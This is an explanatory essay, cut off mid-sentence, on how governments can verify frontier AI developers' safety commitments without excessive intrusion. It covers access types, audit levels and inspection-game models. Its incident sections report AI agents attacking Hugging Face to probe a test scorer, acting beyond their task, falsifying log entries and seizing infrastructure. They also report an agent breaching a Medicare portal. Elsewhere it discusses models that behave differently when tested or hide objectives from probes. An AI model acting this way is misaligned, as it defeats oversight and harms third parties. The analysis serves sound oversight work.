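# Verifying AI developers' safety commitments without excessive government intrusion

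## Safety commitments, verification and intrusion

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most have made safety commitments, which state how they will test, secure, train or release those models. Some of these commitments are voluntary and some are legal duties. Governments, customers, insurers and rival developers want to know whether the companies keep them, but most of the evidence is inside the companies. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes an information gap between the people who carry out a company's safety rules and almost everyone else, including the company's own board.

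Verification means gathering evidence, beyond the developer's own word, on whether it has kept a commitment. A company can fully comply with a weak commitment, so Homewood and colleagues' separation of compliance from adequacy is useful here, and verification addresses only compliance. Verification also causes intrusion, meaning the exposure and interference a company undergoes when someone checks on it. How much intrusion a check requires depends first on the commitment.

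### Where commitments come from

Public pledges are the loosest kind of safety commitment. Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and eight more followed that September. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists testing before release, spending on cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards, labeling AI-generated content, and sharing information about risks. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) limits any promise that mentions particular models to generative models more powerful overall than the company's most advanced one at the time. A developer could therefore release a series of less powerful models untested without breaking its pledge.

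The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six AI firms (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and the president described it as "self-policing". The signatories agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method, so two signatories could both comply with it while using checks that can't be compared.

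A published safety framework is more specific, setting out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of capability. Homewood and colleagues count twelve companies with such a framework by May 2025, mostly concerned with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework and therefore required stronger safeguards. But a company can amend its own framework. Two weeks before that announcement, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra neared the threshold. A rewrite may well be an improvement, but a verifier must still establish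 which version applied on the day in question.

Statutory duties bind a company even if it no longer supports them. California's SB 53 is the leading American example, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that these laws let companies choose their own risk-management practices, require them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and give government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. Developers therefore still largely determine what their duties require.

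### What would count as proof

Commitments also differ in the kind of fact that would show whether they were kept. Some concern an event, such as running a test before a certain date. A dated record is strong evidence of such an event, provided that it identifies the model tested. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that commercial usefulness and good test results can conflict, which gives a developer a motive to submit one version for evaluation and sell another. The record therefore needs a reliable version identifier, because a genuine test record may otherwise describe a model that no customer uses.

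Other commitments describe a state of affairs, such as the model's weights being secure. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model.) These commitments need continuous, or at least repeated, checks because the state of affairs can change overnight. A security test in March is weak evidence about security in June, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the systems change.

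A commitment to a process, such as having a safety committee review each release, generates written records, but such records are easy to produce. Homewood and colleagues divide the evidence available to a reviewer into four kinds. Structural evidence, such as an organisation chart, shows that the committee exists. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports, shows how it is supposed to work. To learn whether the members read the test results and could have refused the release, a reviewer needs operational evidence from staff interviews and perhaps technical evidence from the company's systems. However, employees may hold back in interviews for fear of retaliation or of breaching a confidentiality agreement.

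Promises about the future, such as a promise to pause training if a model crosses a threshold, are the hardest to verify because there is no conduct to inspect until a model crosses it. Before then, a verifier can only check whether the company measures the capability often enough to notice, whether anyone has the authority to stop a training run, and whether the threshold is definite. Thresholds often aren't definite. OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first Preparedness Framework as "speculative". Other commitments are worded so that no conduct could breach them, as when Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it "may" seek outside expert input before final decisions. Homewood and colleagues recommend that companies replace such clauses with if-then commitments, which name a condition and the action that must follow.

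### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of November 2026, divides a model's life cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During training, the model learns its weights from a large body of data. Further rounds of training make it more helpful and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The developer accumulates code, logs and intermediate versions of the model, some of which were never trained to refuse such requests.

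Developers often start using a model internally before its public release. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that such models write code, carry out AI research, evaluate other models and generate training data for their successors. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI staff can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code repositories and infrastructure. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the possibility that internal systems run with fewer safety constraints than public ones, but describes this as speculation because outsiders have so little information.

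*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that most legal obligations begin at external deployment, when a model is released to the public. SB 53 is a partial exception because it requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries. A promise to test "before release" can therefore miss a period when the model already has privileged access and nobody outside the developer is monitoring it. Internal use continues after release, and Charnock and colleagues deliberately count a model as internally deployed even when the public can also use it.

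Each stage produces confidential material, and its exposure would hurt different people.

| Material | Where it mostly arises | Who loses if it gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Training | The developer, whose investment a thief could copy; the public, if the thief removes the safeguards |
| Code, architecture and training methods | Training | The developer, to competitors who can skip the research |
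| Training data | Training | People whose personal information it contains; the developer, commercially and in court |
| Logs of training, tests and internal use | Training and internal use | The developer, whose methods and plans they reveal; the public, where they show how to defeat a safeguard |
| Customer conversations | Release | Users, and businesses that typed their own secrets into the model |
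| Staff messages and meeting notes | Every stage | Employees who spoke candidly; the developer |
| Legal advice | Every stage | The developer, in later litigation |

A competitor who learned a developer's improved algorithms or model architecture would save time and money. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training a leading model at tens of millions of dollars. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms, including architectures, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

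Some secrets have a stronger claim to protection than others. Keeping safeguards secret protects the public from people who want to get round them. Secrecy about training data protects the individuals in it, but Bucknall and colleagues add that it can also shield a developer from copyright liability or questions about mishandled data. A company can therefore have strong motives to keep a verifier out that have nothing to do with competitors. Homewood and colleagues note that if a review shows a company knew of a harm and did not respond, the finding may help to establish negligence in court. This is one reason they see some advantage in using law firms as reviewers, since a law firm's communications with its client may be privileged.

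One response is to give different recipients different information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that details of training runs go only to government, while information about risks and mitigations also goes to other developers and independent experts. The paper concedes that the two kinds of information are hard to separate. A new technique for making a model behave as intended, for example, is both a safety measure and a commercial advance.

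### Five measures of intrusion

Two checks on the same commitment can differ greatly in how intrusive they are, and five measures capture most of the difference. Scope is how much of the company the verifier sees. Depth is how detailed that view is, from a summary down to the raw files. Duration is how long the check lasts, from a single visit to a permanent presence. Official discretion is how freely the verifier can decide what to look at, when, and how to act on it. Later use is what may happen to the information afterwards, including whether it may go to another agency, a court or the press. A check can be high on one measure and low on another. For example, an unannounced one-day search is short but gives the official wide discretion, whereas an automatic monthly report of one number continues indefinitely but reveals almost nothing else.

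In the first case, the only check on the promise "we test every model for dangerous biological knowledge before release" is a report that the developer publishes. The developer chooses the report's scope, and its depth is limited to a table of scores and some description of the method. The duration of the intrusion is negligible, and no official exercises any discretion. Later use is unlimited because anyone may read the report, but the developer knew that when writing it.

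A check this mild proves little. Readers cannot tell whether "every" is true, because they do not know how many models exist. They also cannot tell whether the tested version is the one on sale, or whether the company "softened or withheld" bad results, as Brundage and colleagues put it. More detail would help only up to a point. Developers already withhold details about biological threats to avoid instructing people who might misuse them, and a fully checkable public report on this subject might be dangerous.

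If the government stations an official at the company, the official can compare the list of models with the list of tests, check the test dates against the release dates, and ask the staff who ran the tests what they found. This is far better evidence, but how much the official must intrude to get it depends on the wording of the promise. To confirm "every", the official must see all the models, including unannounced ones, and so learns the company's release plans. To confirm "before", the official must be present as each release approaches or have trustworthy records. To confirm that the tests were serious, the official needs the questions, the answers and probably a version of the model without safeguards, since a model that refuses to answer may still be able to.

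Scope, depth and duration have all grown, and the other two measures have changed in kind. The official decides which files to request and when. While looking for biology tests, the official may come across a copyright problem or a staff dispute, and unless a rule forbids it, can pass that information to other parts of the government. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access like an employee's, would see much the same things but without the state's powers.

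### Weak checks and strong checks

In general, companies can game weak checks, while strong ones expose company secrets and give officials leverage. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, with stronger checks requiring much more access and money. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can find a dangerous capability that surfaces under standard tests, or an obvious gap between policy and documentation, but not an undisclosed model or deliberate concealment. To catch most concealment, auditors need the third level, where all company activities are presumptively open to them and they have continuous access to internal communications about safety. The estimated cost rises from $300,000–$600,000 for an engagement at the lowest level to several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues attach "very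 high uncertainty" to these figures and consider the top two levels infeasible for now. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, and so have an interest in the demand for audits.

Strong checks carry a risk of leaks, though its size is unclear. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. The 247 incidents involve third parties in general, and there is no count of engagements without incidents, so we can't use them to estimate how likely any one review is to cause an incident.

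Leverage is harder to measure. A developer that needs an official's goodwill for its next release has reason to give way on matters outside any safety commitment, such as how its models answer questions about the government, even if nobody threatens it. Developers can also influence regulators. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that self-regulation would probably not suffice and that regulators needed to see more, but they listed regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry, among their unresolved concerns. An official who spends every day inside one company is exposed to both pressures.

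Bucknall and colleagues give the conflict over secrets a compact form. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and *R*<sub>E</sub> the information that the evaluator requires. A privacy problem exists whenever the two sets overlap:

*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅

Evaluators also have secrets, *P*<sub>E</sub>, such as test questions that a developer could train a model to answer if it saw them. The problem is mutual when *P*<sub>E</sub> overlaps with what the owner requires, *R*<sub>M</sub>, and *R*<sub>E</sub> also overlaps with *P*<sub>M</sub>. In the biology example, *R*<sub>E</sub> contains the full list of models and the version without safeguards, and a developer would put both in *P*<sub>M</sub>. The evaluator can shrink this overlap by asking for less and accepting weaker proof, or can look for a way to get the answer without seeing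 the secret. Neither step by itself limits an official's discretionary power over the company, which would remain even if the two sets no longer overlapped.

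## What each kind of access can show

An evaluator who wants to ask a developer for less access has to know what each kind of access can prove. The kinds below are listed roughly from least to most intrusive, though staff interviews, which come last, intrude on people more than on technology.

### Public documents

Public documents include safety frameworks, blog posts and system cards, which are the reports that companies publish with a new model. Reading them reveals only what the developer has already chosen to release.

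Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check commitments from such documents alone. They broke the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own wording, and scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company earned a point on an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence; leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

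The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Companies did best on watermarking and tracing AI-generated content, at 92.2%, partly because those with no audio or image models got the points automatically. They did worst on securing model weights. The paper gives that average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, entirely because Palantir has zero in the text and full marks in the results table.

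A zero means only that the scorers found no public proof. A company may have excellent security and good reason to keep quiet about it, and only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting. A point doesn't show that a safety measure works. Anthropic earned one because its published security standard mentions an insider-threat programme. Meta earned one for partnering with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They also could not tell whether the companies had changed anything because of the pledge.

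The scores therefore measure how well a company documents its practices at least as much as how well it behaves. Public documents can show whether a company kept a promise to publish something, and they can reveal a contradiction between two public statements. For most other commitments, they help a verifier decide what to ask for next.

### Confidential documents

Confidential documents include release checklists, decision records, incident reports and full safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use). They can show who approved a release, when, and which test results the approvers had, but not whether staff did what the documents describe.

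A developer can mislead a reader of these files by choosing which ones to hand over, or by handing over too many. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko (2026) in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors sample records at random, compare private documents with their public versions, and count an unjustified refusal against the company. They also want auditors to see compute accounts, which track how a company used its computing power. A large unexplained block of computing time may point to a model missing from the company's list, though reliable accounts are technically hard to produce.

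These files expose launch plans, security weaknesses and frank internal opinions that an opponent in litigation would be glad to have.

### Black-box access

Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs, without seeing its internals. It is good for proving that a capability exists, because a single success, such as writing a working cyberattack, is enough. A tester can also repeat a developer's published tests to check the reported scores.

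A failure to find a dangerous capability proves much less, particularly when testers are short of time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with Astra before its release, but SecureBio got only four. SecureBio disclosed this under a voluntary standard, which states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Evaluators' contracts usually set such terms, and a developer can make a test less thorough by shortening it.

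Even if the developer sells the same version it submitted for testing, a later change to the model's filters, hidden instructions or tools can make the test results out of date. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and it can happen without any intent to deceive.

The model itself may behave differently when tested. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce reported that frontier models adapted to whoever they appeared to be talking to, and answered more cautiously when that person seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, and that newer models' reasoning no longer does.

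Black-box testing exposes little beyond the abilities of an unreleased model.

### Models with safeguards removed

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some inputs and outputs. A tester who can switch these safeguards off learns what the model could do if they failed or if someone who stole the model removed them. Testing without safeguards is the natural way to check a claim that a model falls below a danger threshold.

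Testing a model without safeguards doesn't show how well the safeguards work, so the tester also needs the released version. The result also depends on the tester's skill at drawing out the model's capabilities. A developer could supply an early or weakened version, or one that still refuses some requests. The risk of giving this access is mainly to the public, because criminals would want to steal an unrestricted model.

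### The case against behavioural tests

Testing a model with or without safeguards examines its behaviour. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that such tests cannot support some of the most important claims, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A test records a model's outputs, and a model that hides an objective whenever someone tests it produces the same record as a model that has none. The paper calls a claim "fragile" if an outsider cannot reproduce the check or if the evidence does not support the conclusion, but accepts that a fragile claim may still be true.

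Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds of a hypothesis, makes the argument easier to test. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the model has a hidden objective, and *E* a clean test record:

P(*H* | *E*) / P(not *H* | *E*) = [P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)] × [P(*H*) / P(not *H*)]

If a model can conceal a hidden objective perfectly, a clean test record is equally likely whether or not it has one. The first bracket on the right then equals 1, and testing doesn't change the odds. But if a model with a hidden objective would reveal it in one test out of every thousand, its chance of passing 5,000 independent tests would be 0.999<sup>5000</sup>, or about 0.7%, and a clean record would be strong evidence against a hidden objective. The argument therefore holds only to the extent that models can recognise tests and behave well in all of them.

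Researchers disagree about how good models are at this. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, writes that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, sees "pretty strong evidence" that current systems are not gaming their tasks to serve a very long-term goal. Seth and Sankarapu think behavioural tests can't verify that something is absent, and Mallen's claim is close to that kind, though he limits it to current systems.

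Seth and Sankarapu's other premise is that governments now demand such claims. For 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks, they compare the access implied by the evidence each one accepts with the access that outside verifiers routinely get. They place California's SB 53 in their worst category, where the necessary access isn't available at scale. But a company's own disclosure may satisfy a law, and they expressly leave aside what is legally sufficient. They also checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text. These problems weaken their survey of the law more than they weaken the logical point.

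The point is also limited, because they accept behavioural tests as enough to show that a capability is present and to support bounded claims about bias or robustness.

### Internal logs and reasoning traces

Logs record what a system did and when. A reasoning trace is the text a model produces before it answers or acts. Together they can confirm that a test ran on a particular version of a model on a particular date, and show how a model behaved when it was not being tested.

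In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) coordinated on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Hugging Face could establish from its own systems when the agents lost access, but those systems held no record of the agents' reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, examines that reasoning using OpenAI's internal records. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's automated scorer worked, and found that agents had joined in despite recognising that the attack lay outside their task.

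Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning traces, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. At first OpenAI had given them only about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. METR then tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. This check was valuable because it let outsiders judge how complete the company's selection of records was.

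The investigation still had serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could redact non-public information from the report, although METR states that no redaction affected its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. The investigators could not question the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. Most transcripts lacked some activity, and in about 7% of them agents had falsified a few entries. Agents also gained control over part of OpenAI's infrastructure before the company copied the message data, so METR couldn't rule out that the agents had altered that data.

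Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and METR could not rule out that it had given a misleading account.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted such investigations to cover the causes in training and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The scope agreed with OpenAI excluded both, along with the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did over a few days, but a government can't use it to determine whether OpenAI kept its commitments on safeguards.

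Internal records can also show when a company learned of a problem. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August. The company told the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it. It sent the warning to an email address meant for tips from the public, and agency staff noticed it the next day.

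The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he says the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

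If a company promises to report incidents promptly once it knows of them, a regulator checking that promise needs to know when the company learned of each one. A regulator could not have found that date in raw logs, because OpenAI only discovered the breach in a later review of past runs. That wider review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. A dated register of incidents, with a history of edits, would be far smaller and more useful. But a company could still delay an entry, so a verifier would need to compare the register with a sample of staff messages or logs.

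### White-box access and training data

White-box access lets an evaluator inspect a model's weights and internal computations. Grey-box access reveals only some of the internals. Either can help confirm that the audited model is the one customers use. An evaluator who can retrain a copy can also test how easy its safeguards are to remove.

Seth and Sankarapu propose white-box access as the remedy for hidden properties. One of their main tools is the linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity. They cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If only one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe that accurate would still raise about 100 false alarms for every deceptive response it caught. They also cite an exercise in which teams with interpretability tools were better at uncovering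 a model's hidden objective than a team that lacked both the tools and access to the data. Because of that second difference, the result doesn't show how much the tools alone helped.

The strongest objection, as they acknowledge, is that probes could make fragile claims look more scientific. A developer could train a model to produce reassuring internal signals without making it any safer. They therefore want probe results to agree with experiments that alter parts of the model's computation and with comparisons of the model before and after safety training. They think probes and smaller experiments are practical inside a secure enclave for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), but that the full set of methods isn't practical for models above about 400 billion. White-box access can strengthen the evidence that a frontier model has or lacks a hidden property,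 but it can't yet prove that the model lacks one.

An evaluator with access to the training data can search it for material that the developer promised to exclude, or for test questions that would inflate the model's scores. The evaluator cannot tell from the data alone what the model learned, and the developer could leave out the parts that would reveal a problem. Checking for omissions requires a reliable record linking the data to the finished model, which cryptographic methods might eventually provide. Both kinds of access expose some of the most sensitive material a developer holds.

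### Private staff interviews

Interviews are the best way to find out whether a written process works, and staff can also explain other evidence. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of what the transcripts showed.

However, a sincere employee may be wrong, and few employees know the whole company. A developer can also choose the interviewees, prepare them or sit in on the conversation. It has less influence if the verifier picks the interviewees and speaks to them without management present, though it can still prepare them. Interviews mainly expose the employees themselves.

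| Access | Can confirm | Cannot confirm | How a developer could mislead | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Promises to publish | Private conduct | Omit bad results | Nothing new |
| Confidential documents | Dates, approvals, stated reasons | That practice matched the paperwork | Select files or swamp the reader | Plans, weaknesses, legal risks |
| Black-box access | That a capability exists; refusals in the cases tested | That a capability or hidden objective is absent | Swap versions; cut testing time | Abilities of unreleased models |
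| Safeguards removed | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | How well the safeguards work | Supply a weaker version | A dangerous model |
| Logs and reasoning traces | What happened, and when | Unlogged activity; root causes | Narrow the dates or the search | Methods, internal work, user data |
| White-box access | Some internal properties; the model's identity | That a hidden objective is absent | Train the model to pass the probe | The weights |
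| Training data | Whether the data supplied contains banned material or test questions | What the model learned | Leave data out | Personal data, trade secrets |
| Private interviews | How a process works in practice | Technical facts staff don't know | Choose or coach the staff | Employees' candid views |

### The assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), the audit levels introduced in the previous section.

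| Level | Main access | What auditors could then conclude | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions; reasoning traces; control over safety filters; a few internal documents and interviews | Several weeks of testing found no sign of a given capability | Capabilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access; all safeguards removable; samples of logs and training data; compute records; interviews across several departments | The company followed its release process, and its test results are reproducible | Problems in systems they didn't sample; secret training runs |
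| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | The company complied even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

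Audits at higher levels cover more of the company, as well as going into more depth, because risk can vary across a company's systems. A developer may have a well-protected public product and a riskier internal tool with broader permissions. An AAL-1 audit of the product could be accurate in every detail and still give readers false confidence about the company.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. These levels are less helpful when a government has one narrow question. METR's investigation used detailed logs of internal test runs, which auditors would not normally see below AAL-2, but it lasted six days and concerned one incident. The depth, breadth and duration of access don't have to increase together, so a verifier who needs only one of them can ask for less of the others.

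### The least access for each commitment

Public documents are enough to verify a promise to publish a framework or a test report. To verify a promise to test a model before release, the verifier needs the dated test record, the release record, and a way to match the tested version to the one on sale. Brief black-box access may be enough to match them. If the promise covers "every" model, the verifier also needs the full list of models, and compute accounts to check the list against.

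Testers need to test a model without its safeguards to verify a commitment to keep it below a danger threshold. Compliance documents alone would show only that the company believed its own results. To verify that safeguards work, testers need black-box access to the released version, and they need to repeat the tests after significant changes.

Developers must keep model weights secure continuously, but a verifier does not need to see the weights to check this. Access logs, permission lists and repeated penetration tests are better evidence and expose less. To check a process such as committee review, a random sample of decision records and a few private interviews should be enough. To check a promise to report incidents, a verifier needs the dated incident register and a way to test it for missing entries.

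Verifying a promise to pause training at a threshold requires the current capability results and a document naming who can stop a run. If the company announces a pause, verification also requires compute records.

No existing form of access can verify a promise that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that if their proposed methods fail, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove. A developer could instead promise to run specified tests and probes on every model and to report each failure. A verifier could check that promise by reading the test logs and repeating a sample of the tests.

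## How often and how deeply to inspect

A verifier who knows which records to check must still decide how often to request them and how closely to examine them. More checking should deter more breaches, but it costs more and exposes more of the company. Economists who study law enforcement have a simple way to estimate how much checking is enough.

### When a breach does not pay

Suppose a developer has promised to run certain safety tests before every release and is thinking of skipping them. Let *g* be its gain from skipping them, perhaps by launching ahead of a rival. Let *p* be the chance that a verifier inspects the release, *d* the chance that an inspection detects the breach, and *F* the penalty. The breach does not pay if

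*p* × *d* × *F* > *g*

This assumes that the developer keeps its gain even after a penalty, knows all four numbers and cares only about the average outcome. Suppose the penalty is $1.2 billion and the gain is $300 million. Then *p* × *d* must exceed 300/1,200, or 0.25. A shallow check, such as reading documents the company selected, might detect the breach 30% of the time (*d* = 0.3). A deep check, with original test logs and private interviews, might detect it 90% of the time (*d* = 0.9). The table shows the share of releases the verifier would have to inspect.

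| Penalty | Shallow check (*d* = 0.3) | Deep check (*d* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million | Impossible | More than 56% |
| $1.2 billion | More than 83% | More than 28% |
| $2.4 billion | More than 42% | More than 14% |

Depth, frequency and penalty can therefore replace one another, within limits. Tripling the depth cuts the necessary frequency by two-thirds, and doubling the penalty halves it. But with a $600 million penalty, shallow checks on every release would cost a cheating developer only $180 million on average, less than its gain.

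At the $1.2 billion penalty, a verifier using shallow checks needs three times as many as one using deep checks. Deep checks are therefore less intrusive overall if each exposes less than three times as much information as a shallow check. Comparing average exposure is less useful for secrets such as model weights, because a single leak could do permanent damage.

Bad publicity is also a deterrent, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds reputational loss to the penalty in its version of the condition. If a published finding would cost our developer another $300 million in business, the threshold would drop from 0.25 to 0.2.

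The same work shows how repeated audits raise the chance of catching a fault. In its example, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls (internal safeguards and procedures) each year and detects a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular fault is 0.8 × 8/20 = 0.32 in one audit and 1 − (1 − 0.32)<sup>3</sup> = 0.686 over three. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that governments should raise the detection rate rather than hire more auditors. The formula alone doesn't support that preference, since inspecting 10 controls instead of 8 helps exactly as much as raising the detection rate from 80% to 100%. The better argument is that automated checks can raise the detection rate cheaply.

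The formula also holds only if each audit has an independent chance of detecting a violation. If the auditor's method can't reveal a model that the company left off its list, repeating the audit won't reveal it either.

### When the inspector also has a choice

We have so far assumed a fixed inspection rate, but an inspector with a limited budget will visit less often if companies seem to be complying. Game theorists model this as an inspection game, in which the developer chooses whether to comply and the inspector simultaneously chooses whether to inspect. Let *c* be the cost of an inspection, *v* the value the inspector places on catching a breach, and *h* the harm from the breach. Each cell gives the developer's average payoff, followed by the inspector's.

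| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0; −*c* | 0; 0 |
| Breach | *g* − *dF*; *dv* − *c* − *h* | *g*; −*h* |

If the developer would comply when sure of an inspection (*dF* > *g*), and inspecting is worth the cost when a breach is certain (*dv* > *c*), then no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the developer always complies, the inspector saves money by not inspecting, which makes a breach profitable. If the developer always breaches, the inspector always inspects, and the developer would do better to comply.

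The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side acts unpredictably, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its options. The developer is indifferent when *g* − *pdF* = 0, and the inspector is indifferent when the expected value of catching a breach equals the cost of looking. If *q* is the probability of a breach, this gives

*p*\* = *g* / (*dF*) and *q*\* = *c* / (*dv*)

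With deep checks and the earlier figures, *p*\* is about 28%. If an inspection costs $5 million and the inspector values catching a breach at $100 million, *q*\* is 5/90, or about one release in 18.

The penalty doesn't appear in the formula for *q*\*, so doubling it to $2.4 billion leaves the breach rate unchanged. The inspector responds by inspecting half as often, which makes a breach as tempting to the developer as it was before. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies this kind of game to the oversight of AI systems, calls this result the "paradox of penalties" and notes that researchers have debated whether it holds in games with many rounds or players. In the simple game, a government can reduce breaches only by making inspections cheaper or more revealing, or by giving inspectors a stronger incentive to catch breaches.

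The paradox disappears if the inspector can't cut back on inspections. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership, meaning that the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. Suppose a law requires deep inspections of a randomly chosen 30% of releases. The developer now does better by complying every time, and in the model breaches fall from one in 18 to none, although the inspector does barely more work than before. This is a good reason to set and fund a minimum inspection rate by law, while keeping secret which releases will be inspected.

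A committed inspector still has to know roughly how much a developer would gain from a breach. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), a model of audits that check whether an AI operator has removed the influence of deleted data, assumes that the auditor knows the relevant characteristics of the operator's model. A government is unlikely to know what an early launch is worth to a frontier developer. If the gain were $400 million instead of $300 million, the 30% rule would fail, because *p* × *d* would be 0.27, below the threshold of 0.33. The legal minimum therefore needs a wide margin for error.

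### When no level of monitoring works

These models include only the inspector's cost of inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) adds the cost to the side being inspected. In its model, one state can secretly arm and another wants to stop it. Arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ* in each period. The monitoring state detects an attempt with probability *τ*, which is low if it must rely on spies and satellites and higher if the arming state opens its sites.

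An arms-control deal saves both states the cost of an arms race or a war. *S* is that saving, and it is also the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance and later withdraw. The arming state won't cheat in secret if

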